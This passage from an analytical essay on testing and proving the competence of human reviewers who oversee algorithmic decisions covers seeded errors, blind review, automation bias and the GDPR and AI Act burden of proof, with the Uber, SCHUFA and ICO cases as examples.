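Closed claims with the names changed are safer because the caseworker's answer affects nobody, but they are easier to recognise as tests. The dates may be wrong, the claimant may have no history in other systems, and a caseworker who phones for a missing document will find that the number does not work. Airports have a similar problem. In one study, screeners judged that 24 per cent of a representative sample of projected images had visible artefacts and 26 per cent showed unrealistic scenarios.

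If reviewers recognise the seeded cases, the office will overestimate their catch rate. Suppose a caseworker spots a quarter of the seeded files as fakes and overrides them all, and catches 60 per cent of the rest. Her measured rate is 70 per cent, although she catches only 60 per cent of real errors.

The office can reduce this problem by also seeding closed claims whose recommendations were correct. These claims would have the same odd dates and dead telephone numbers, so a caseworker who overrode every suspicious-looking file would override them too. The office could also use them to measure the false-override rate, which it cannot do with seeded errors alone.

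### Blind second review

The office could have a second caseworker decide some of the same claims, which avoids altering any files. The EDPS describes two versions of this "four-eyes principle". In sequential review, a colleague sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. In parallel review, two people assess the case without knowing each other's answer. Parallel review is the better measure, because a colleague who can see the first answer may simply agree with it. For the same reason, the office should hide the system's recommendation from the second caseworker.

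Rechecking even 5 per cent of a caseworker's 4,000 files a year would take a colleague as long as the 200-file entry test, and a random sample would contain far fewer errors than the test did. The EDPS recommends more intensive sampling where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and the office could draw extra files from claims with unusual income. Because these claims are harder than average, it would have to weight the results. It would also have to keep some random files in the sample to find errors that nobody expected.

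The colleague also makes mistakes. Suppose the system is wrong in 40 of 1,000 claims, the caseworker accepts every recommendation, and the colleague, deciding without the system, gets 80 wrong. If their mistakes never fall on the same claim, they disagree on 120 claims, and the caseworker is right in 80 of them. If the office treated the colleague's answer as correct, most of the errors it recorded against the caseworker would be the colleague's. The office therefore needs someone else to settle the disagreements, preferably without knowing who gave which answer.

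Agreement between two reviewers can also mislead. If each misses a quarter of the errors and their misses are unrelated, about 6 per cent of the errors will get past both. But if neither knows that the system counts back-payments as savings, both may miss the same quarter, and the office will take their agreement as proof that the decisions were right. The office could reduce this risk by choosing a second reviewer from another team or with different training.

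Blind review works best before a decision is issued. The EDPS points out that when organisations check a sample of decisions afterwards, the harm may already have happened, and people whose cases were not in the sample do not benefit.

### Deciding before the recommendation appears

The office could also have the caseworker record her own decision before she sees the recommendation, and then let her change it. Seeded errors and second reviews can show that she accepted a wrong recommendation, but only a record of her earlier decision shows whether she would have got the claim right without the system.

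Suppose the system is wrong in 50 claims. Maria initially decides 40 of them correctly but then defers to the system on 15 of those, which leaves her with 25. Jonas initially decides only 25 correctly and keeps to all of them. Both have a catch rate of 50 per cent. Jonas needs a course on benefits law, but the course would not help Maria much, because she knows the work and defers too easily.

The office has to know the right answers to calculate these figures. Without those answers, it can still count how often a caseworker who first disagreed with the system changed her answer to match the system's. If she does so nine times out of ten, either the system is usually right when they differ or she is deferring to it. The office can reopen a few of those files to find out which.

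This method would resolve much of the doubt about VioGén. An officer could write down the risk level she expected before seeing the software's. The police would then know how often officers independently agree with the system, and how often they think the level is too high but cannot lower it.

One drawback is that the method takes time, because the caseworker has to decide the whole claim herself. The EDPS recommends it for tasks that are not urgent, and most offices would have time to use it only on a sample of claims. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft has a simpler variant, in which assessors regularly receive a case that they must decide without the algorithm. This tests whether they can still decide cases themselves, but not whether they defer to the system.

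The office must also hide every clue to the recommendation. If a lender sends its reviewers only the applications that the system recommends refusing, the reviewers know the recommendation before they open the file. The lender would have to mix in some that the system recommends approving.

It is less certain that recording a decision first makes reviewers more accurate. The EDPS suggests that it can reduce automation bias, and cites the X-ray experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues. But the doctors in that experiment received advice with every case, so it did not compare deciding before seeing the advice with deciding after. If the method reduces the bias, Maria will defer to the system less on the sampled files than on ordinary ones, and the office will underestimate how much she usually defers. Some reviewers may also enter a careless first answer because they know the system's answer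 is coming, while others may stick to theirs out of pride.

### Later outcomes

A lender can use repayment, seemingly the most objective measure, to check only the loans a reviewer approved. It never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

| System recommends | Reviewer decides | Does the lender learn who was right? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Yes |
| Approve | Refuse | No |
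| Refuse | Approve | Yes |
| Refuse | Refuse | No |

The missing outcomes can make the worse reviewer look better. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 applications that the system recommends refusing, and 300 of the applicants in each group would repay.

| | Cautious reviewer | Bold reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals overridden | 20 | 200 |
| Borrowers who repay | 19 (95%) | 170 (85%) |
| Good borrowers still refused | 281 | 130 |
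| Wrong decisions in total | 282 | 160 |

The lender can see only the first two rows, so the cautious reviewer looks better. But the bold reviewer makes far fewer mistakes, and would do less damage even if a bad loan cost twice as much as turning away a good customer.

The lender can recover part of the missing information by assigning applications at random, so that the two reviewers receive similar applicants. The bold reviewer's results then show that many of the people whom the cautious reviewer refused would have repaid. The lender still can't tell whether applicants whom both would refuse would have repaid. To find out, it could approve some of them at random, but this costs money and leaves some borrowers with debts they cannot pay. It could also check whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but those loans may have had different terms, and some applicants will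 not have found another lender.

In domestic violence cases, the decision itself may change the outcome. If no attack follows after an officer raises a woman's risk level and police patrol near her home, the officer may have overestimated the danger or the patrols may have prevented an attack. To tell which, researchers would need a comparable group of women without protection, which Eticas reports is impossible for legal, ethical and social reasons. The historical data also record new arrests and convictions, so unreported violence is missing.

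An attack on a woman in the low-risk group does not by itself prove that the officer judged badly either. The Star reports that dozens of women whom VioGén had rated at no or low risk were later murdered. In November 2024, Spain had more than 100,000 active cases, about 85 per cent of them at the lower risk levels. In a group that large, some women will suffer serious violence even if every officer has used the available information well. To judge the officer, someone has to reopen the file and check what the officer could have known at the time. The same is true when a loan that had a 95 per cent chance of repayment is not repaid.

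### Monitoring the reviewers

All of these methods produce a record of how well named employees do their jobs, and the record can change how they work. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make assessors less willing to question the algorithm openly. The Polish trainer who warned staff not to correct the system's results said the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

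Reviewers may also override too often, depending on what their employer penalises. If the office disciplines caseworkers for missing seeded errors but never checks their overrides, they can protect themselves by overriding whenever they have any doubt, and claimants would suffer more mistakes like Tom's. If the office penalises only wrong overrides, caseworkers are safest accepting everything.

The Dutch authority says an organisation should not punish assessors for a mistaken override, but must still be able to assess the quality of their work. The benefits office could tell caseworkers that some files are tests, without saying which, and show them the result as soon as they have decided. Managers could see team figures, and individual scores only after enough cases to make them meaningful. Results from twenty seeded errors would not justify disciplining anyone, but if a caseworker caught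 only three, the upper limit on her catch rate would be about 36 per cent. The office would then have good reason to look at her files, starting with how many it had given her each day.

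## Who must show that a reviewer is competent, and what counts as proof?

Even if the benefits office collects test scores, seeded-error results and workload figures only to manage its caseworkers, those records become evidence when a claimant or regulator challenges a decision, and the office will usually have to produce them. In the best-known disputes so far, the parties argued mainly about whether a person had done any real work on the decision, and much less about that person's competence.

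### Who has to prove it?

Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, a controller must "be able to demonstrate" that it follows data protection principles. The EU's Court of Justice applied this strictly in December 2023, after hackers stole data from the Bulgarian tax agency and people sued for damages. The agency had to prove that its security had been adequate. The case did not concern automated decisions, but the same reasoning would require a lender to prove that its reviewer took a genuine part in refusing a loan. The applicant could hardly prove the opposite, since she has only the refusal letter.

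Article 22 supports the same conclusion. Mike (2026) explains in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that the Court settled an old dispute in its SCHUFA judgment by treating the article as a prohibition in principle. A lender can avoid the prohibition by showing that an exception covers the refusal or that the refusal was not solely automated. It needs evidence about its reviewer only if it argues the latter. To fine the lender, a regulator must still establish a breach, but a lender without records will struggle to defend itself.

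Article 16 of the AI Act requires providers to demonstrate on request that their systems conform, whereas Article 26 requires deployers only to cooperate with the authorities. An authority that wanted to fine a lender for assigning an incompetent reviewer would therefore probably have to prove that the reviewer was incompetent. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In practice this gives the lender little relief, because it is also a controller under the GDPR and bears the burden of proof there for the same employee.

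Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that "necessary competence" in Article 26(2) takes part of its meaning from Article 14. If so, deployers as well as providers must help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. They argue that a warning in the manual is not enough, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and a warning that changes nothing does not achieve that. Nobody can see into a reviewer's mind, but they point out that courts already establish states of mind, such as criminal intent, from outward evidence.

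### What records could show

A single wrong decision is weak evidence of automation bias, because even careful reviewers make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier note that researchers usually need many decisions to establish a bias, and that re-enacting a reviewer's work as an experiment would cost too much for most disputes. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the reviewer learnt about automation bias and check the time stamps for signs of inattention.

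Time stamps are more useful for disproving a review than for proving one. If the lender's log shows that the reviewer confirmed the refusal 11 seconds after opening the file, he cannot have read the creditor's letter properly. A gap of 15 minutes doesn't prove that he read it, because he may have been away from his desk.

The reviewer's written reasons are better evidence of competence. A note such as "creditor confirms debt settled, score still counts it as open" shows that he found the creditor's letter and knew something about both lending and the system, whereas "Reviewed and agreed" could be written on any file. To show that he could do the work in general, the lender would also need his test result, the software version he was tested on, his workload, and a record of what happened when he overrode a recommendation.

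The AI Act requires companies to record and keep only some of this material. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but an applicant may sue after that. Article 12(3) requires logs to identify the people who checked a match, but only for remote biometric identification. A lender that keeps only what the Act requires might be unable to show who reviewed a loan, let alone whether that person was competent. It has to keep records for longer, but for a period it can justify, because the GDPR does not let it keep personal data indefinitely.

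Even with complete logs, it may be unclear whether the reviewer was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues in which the provider of a hiring system considers a shortlist unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of another's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system shortlists three women and four men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the shortlist fails the provider's test, but one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer who accepts the shortlist may have missed a sign of discrimination or may have judged that a difference of one person proves little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the reviewer should apply EU discrimination law, which depends heavily on context, rather than the provider's threshold.

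### Uber's fraud reviewers

Two Amsterdam courts considered Uber's description of its fraud reviewers and reached opposite conclusions about three of the four drivers involved. Uber had deactivated the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said its software only flagged suspicious activity, which employees on a specialised risk team then investigated. Their protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's signal, and two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account.

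In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description of its own team as sufficient proof. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a law firm's summary, the court found meaningful human intervention based on Uber's statement that the team drew on its own knowledge and experience. In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola, a similar company, to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation.

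On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found Uber's evidence of human involvement insufficient. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions about three of the drivers, and that the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted them. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the investigators worked in Kraków and that Uber had not shown that their work was much more than symbolic. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver before deciding on permanent deactivation. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* describes the ruling as a rejection of Uber's "human in the loop" defence.

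The fourth driver lost on this point because nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which made human intervention sufficiently plausible. The interview is good evidence that a person took part, but it doesn't show that the interviewer understood fraud or the software.

None of these summaries reports a finding about the team's training or qualifications. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch case note on the Uber and Ola rulings, repeats the 2018 guidelines' standard that the person who intervenes must be authorised and able (*bevoegd en bekwaam*) to change the decision. But according to the summaries, the evidence that decided the case concerned what the reviewers had done.

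The appeal rulings also make it harder for people to find out whether a reviewer was competent. Metikoš explains that the court limited the GDPR's right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. A driver needs this information to challenge the claim that a competent person made the decision, but has a right to it only if the claim is false. Metikoš criticises the limit and cites a 2020 decision in which the Austrian data protection authority granted this information for a decision that was not fully automated. Article 86 of the AI Act has since addressed part of the problem by giving people a right to an explanation of the system's role in many high-risk decisions, including those a person makes, but it does not mention the reviewer's qualifications.

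The Uber and Ola rulings did prevent the companies from invoking trade secrets to refuse all the information people had a right to. Mike reports that the Court of Justice ruled similarly in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), leaving courts and regulators to balance secrecy against explanation.

Regulators have also focused on whether anybody took part in the decision. On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of 824.99 million euros against Uber for suspending or deactivating drivers through automated decisions without meaningful human involvement, according to Cripps' *Uber’s €825 million fine* (2026). The events took place between 2018 and 2022, according to the press account in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. The authority said computers had permanently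 deactivated some drivers with low ratings. Uber replied that it had never automated permanent deactivations and suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief.

Mike's analysis of European rulings comes closer to addressing competence. He concludes that review is only nominal if reviewers lack the authority to depart from the output or have no criteria for interpreting it. Review could therefore be nominal if a lender gives an intelligent, well-trained employee a score of 412 without telling him what it means.

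### Hiring managers and red candidates

The ICO found a similar lack of proof when it examined how British employers use automated recruitment tools. Most employers believed the tools only supported their decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand, but the evidence indicated that the decisions were in practice solely automated. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied.

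In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every candidate. She concentrates on the green ones, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though she clicked the button to reject them.

A trained manager can review one candidate properly and then accept the algorithm's decision on the next without checking it. Her training certificate or a good test score would not prove that she reviewed a particular rejection. To prove that, her employer needs evidence from the rejected candidate's own file. Employers are least likely to have evidence in those files, because managers spend their time on the people they may hire.

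The ICO expects employers either to ensure meaningful human involvement for every candidate or to apply the safeguards for solely automated decisions. Some employers would find it easier to admit that their decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

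### When the score has already decided

In the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice considered a bank's refusal to give a woman a loan, which seemed to be the decision of a person at the bank. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, had given the bank a score for her. When she asked SCHUFA for information about the score, it gave her some but withheld the details of its method, and argued that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

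The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice was concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The bank would not know how the score came about, and the rules on automated decisions would not require the agency, which did know, to explain it.

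Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment more broadly, as a test of whether the automated step decisively determined the outcome, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. A lender could therefore satisfy Article 26(2) of the AI Act with a trained, competent and authorised reviewer and still make a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. In their view, the AI Act focuses on how the provider and deployer set up oversight, whereas the Court examined the whole process of granting a loan.

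This goes further than the judgment, which did not depend on how skilled the bank's staff were. A defender of human review could answer that the score no longer determines the outcome when a competent reviewer weighs it against other evidence. That is a fair reply, but it depends on what the reviewer does in practice, which ability alone does not prove.

Suppose the loan reviewer upholds 980 of 1,000 recommended refusals. He may be following the score, or he may agree with it because most of the refusals are sound. The lender could find out by having him record his own decision on a sample of files before he sees the score. If he would have refused 95 of 100 sampled applicants anyway, the lender can argue that the score determined few of the outcomes. If he would have approved 40 of them but changed his mind when he saw the score, the lender has a problem under Article 22, even if he did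 well in his entry test.

The European Data Protection Board and the EDPS had been more optimistic in their 2021 joint opinion on the draft AI Act, writing that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The two positions are compatible if "qualified" oversight means that reviewers use their qualifications when they review decisions.

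### What the official texts leave open

As of December 2026, the main official texts include competence requirements for reviewers, but no test or pass mark that a regulator could use to judge a particular reviewer. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, comes closest to a procedure. It requires the organisation to determine what competence its staff need, make sure they have it and keep evidence. The organisation sets the required level, so an auditor can confirm that a benefits office follows its own criteria even if those criteria are too low.

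| Text | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 guidelines on Article 22 GDPR | A reviewer needs authority and competence and should consider all relevant data | What competence means and how to check it |
| 2021 joint opinion on the draft AI Act | Qualified oversight could ensure respect for Article 22 | What makes an overseer qualified |
| AI Act Article 26(2) | Deployers must assign competent overseers | How much competence is "necessary" |
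| Commission guidelines on Article 26 | Legislators ordered them in July 2026 | The legislators did not define competence for the Commission |
| European standards on human oversight | Evidence that a system's design meets Article 14 | Whether the deployer chose a competent person |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A duty to set criteria and keep evidence | The level of the criteria |
| ICO draft guidance | A list of what reviewers should understand | How well they must understand it, and how to test them |

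CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's standards bodies, are writing standards to support the AI Act, but even the completed standards may not help deployers prove that their reviewers are competent. Under Article 40, if a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is presumed to meet the Act's design requirements, including Article 14. The presumption does not extend to Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties. A lender could buy a system that meets every standard and still have to prove in some other way that its reviewer can use it.

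The standards could nevertheless describe good tests. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, so that the requirements change as knowledge improves. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement empirically might be the "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would impose that cost on every high-risk system. A checklist verified by psychologists would be cheaper, but it would not measure what reviewers do.

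### Three ways to supply the proof

Without an official test, organisations could declare their own reviewers competent, publish information about them, or send them to an independent examiner.

Self-declaration is the least expensive option. The benefits office writes down what its reviewers must know, tests them and signs a statement that they passed. It knows the work better than an outsider would, and it can adapt the test when the software changes. But the office also has an interest in its reviewers passing, and someone reading the statement cannot tell whether the test was demanding.

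The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84 per cent of organisations that use AI said they check its output, and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. The recruiters whom the ICO examined more closely had also thought their oversight was real. The two groups differ, so the comparison does not show that the 84 per cent were wrong, but it does suggest that regulators should ask for the evidence behind such statements.

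The AI Act relies on self-assessment at an earlier stage too. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that a system in a sensitive field poses no significant risk, for example because it only checks work a person has already finished. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can still lead that person to defer to the system. If the provider is wrong and nobody notices, the duty to assign a competent overseer never takes effect. A provider cannot claim this exemption for a system that scores individual borrowers, because the Act always treats profiling people in these fields as high-risk.

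Public disclosure lets outsiders question an organisation's claims. Article 42 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report twice a year on their content moderators' numbers, qualifications, language skills, training and support. A journalist can then ask why a platform has so few moderators for a widely spoken language.

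These reports describe moderators' qualifications and training more than their performance. The platforms must publish accuracy indicators for their automated tools but not for their moderators. They must also report how often complaints led them to reverse a decision, which gives some indication of quality, but only for decisions that users complained about. If lenders had to publish similar reports, they could all write that their reviewers hold degrees and have completed 20 hours of training. The share of errors that reviewers catch in test cases would be more informative, though a lender that used easy cases would look better than one that used hard ones. In a benefits office with three reviewers, publishing results could also reveal how individuals performed.

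Independent certification deals with the conflict of interest. ISO/IEC 17024, an international standard for bodies that certify people, requires them to define the competence a job needs, examine candidates fairly and reliably, protect their own impartiality and set rules for renewing certificates. An employer could rely on the certificate instead of building its own test, and a reviewer could take it to another job.

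Certification could also let offices share the work of building a realistic test. Two caseworkers would each have to check about 4,000 files to build one for a system that is wrong in 1 per cent of claims. At 20 minutes a file, that would take about 2,670 hours in total, or about 53 hours per office if fifty offices that use the same system divided the work.

The saving disappears if the offices use different systems. A certificate earned on one system does not show that the holder would improve decisions on another, because the pass mark depends on the system's error rate. A software update could make the certificate obsolete within weeks. A general certificate in overseeing AI would probably test the kind of knowledge that a general course teaches, which did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from planted errors. An examiner who tests candidates in a quiet room also learns nothing about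 their workload at the office or what happens when they disagree with the system.

### Could anyone do the job?

All three methods assume that some people can review algorithmic decisions well. Green (2022) questions that assumption in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None of those seven defined "meaningful" or gave a standard for deciding whether a review qualified.

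Green accepts that laws often use vague standards, but he argues that at least some part of the standard should improve decisions, and he finds little evidence that any does. Policies require that reviewers be free to disagree with the system, but people often use that freedom badly. American judges, for instance, have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. Policies also require reviewers to understand the system, but explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Reviewers must also weigh all the relevant information, yet London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate.

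He concludes that human oversight gives the public false comfort and lets agencies adopt systems they should have rejected. He proposes that an agency justify a system in a written report before using it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision, that it is trustworthy, and that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. Developers would first run quick, cheap experiments with members of the public, then experiments with the professionals who will use the system. The agency would also plan how to monitor reviewers afterwards. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could use the system.

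Green would give people and algorithms different roles depending on how much discretion a decision requires. Checking whether a bank balance exceeds the savings limit requires little, so a trustworthy system could do most of it. Deciding whether a claimant made reasonable efforts to find a cheaper flat requires a lot, so a person should decide, with help from an algorithm only if research shows that it improves the decision.

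One reply is that average results don't show what the best reviewers can do. Accuracy varied so widely among the passport staff that an agency could gain a lot by testing its reviewers and selecting the best. Green himself cites the study of child-welfare call workers who overrode many wrong scores, and he leaves open how much could be achieved through better design and training. But selection helps less when a system is very accurate, because even a few false overrides can outweigh the errors a reviewer catches.

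Legislators adopted the AI Act after Green wrote, and the wording of Article 26(2) goes beyond the policies he examined. But the article does not require deployers to test, before a system goes into use, whether people can oversee it, which is the evidence Green wants. A competence duty concerns whether a particular reviewer is good enough, while Green's test would also show when nobody is. In that case, the agency should change the system or stop using it instead of giving its reviewers more training.

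Small agencies would struggle to run the experiments his proposal requires, and members of the public who complete online tasks may behave differently from experienced caseworkers. Public approval has a precedent in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent to use surveillance technology, but private lenders have no equivalent body to approve their systems. A regulator could require lenders to run the experiments without also requiring a vote.

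Some problems would remain even with perfect reviewers. Green points out that critics object to what some facial recognition and predictive policing systems are used for. A reviewer who removed every error would make such a system more accurate and harder to oppose.

### Who takes the blame?

Green also fears that oversight policies turn reviewers into scapegoats. He describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the officers who had used the match, the police chief blamed a poor investigation, and the department disciplined a detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief and the companies had given officers the system, which the chief had said was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

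A competence duty could make it easier for an employer to blame the reviewer for a bad system's mistakes, because the employer could point to the reviewer's signed certificate. Independent certification might add to the pressure on reviewers, because they could lose the certificate over mistakes that began with the system, and with it the chance of similar work elsewhere.

The AI Act gives a partial answer by placing the duty to assign competent reviewers on the deployer. An employer that blames a wrong decision on an incompetent reviewer therefore admits that it assigned the wrong person. It can avoid that admission by saying that the reviewer was competent but careless, and good competence records would support that defence.

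The same records can also protect the reviewer, provided they cover his working conditions as well as his ability. If the lender's test showed that he catches 75 per cent of wrong recommendations, the lender knew when it appointed him that he would miss about one in four, so one missed error does not show that he was careless. If the log shows that he had 300 files that day, or that his manager had questioned his last five overrides, the lender will have to explain the workload or the questioning before it criticises him.
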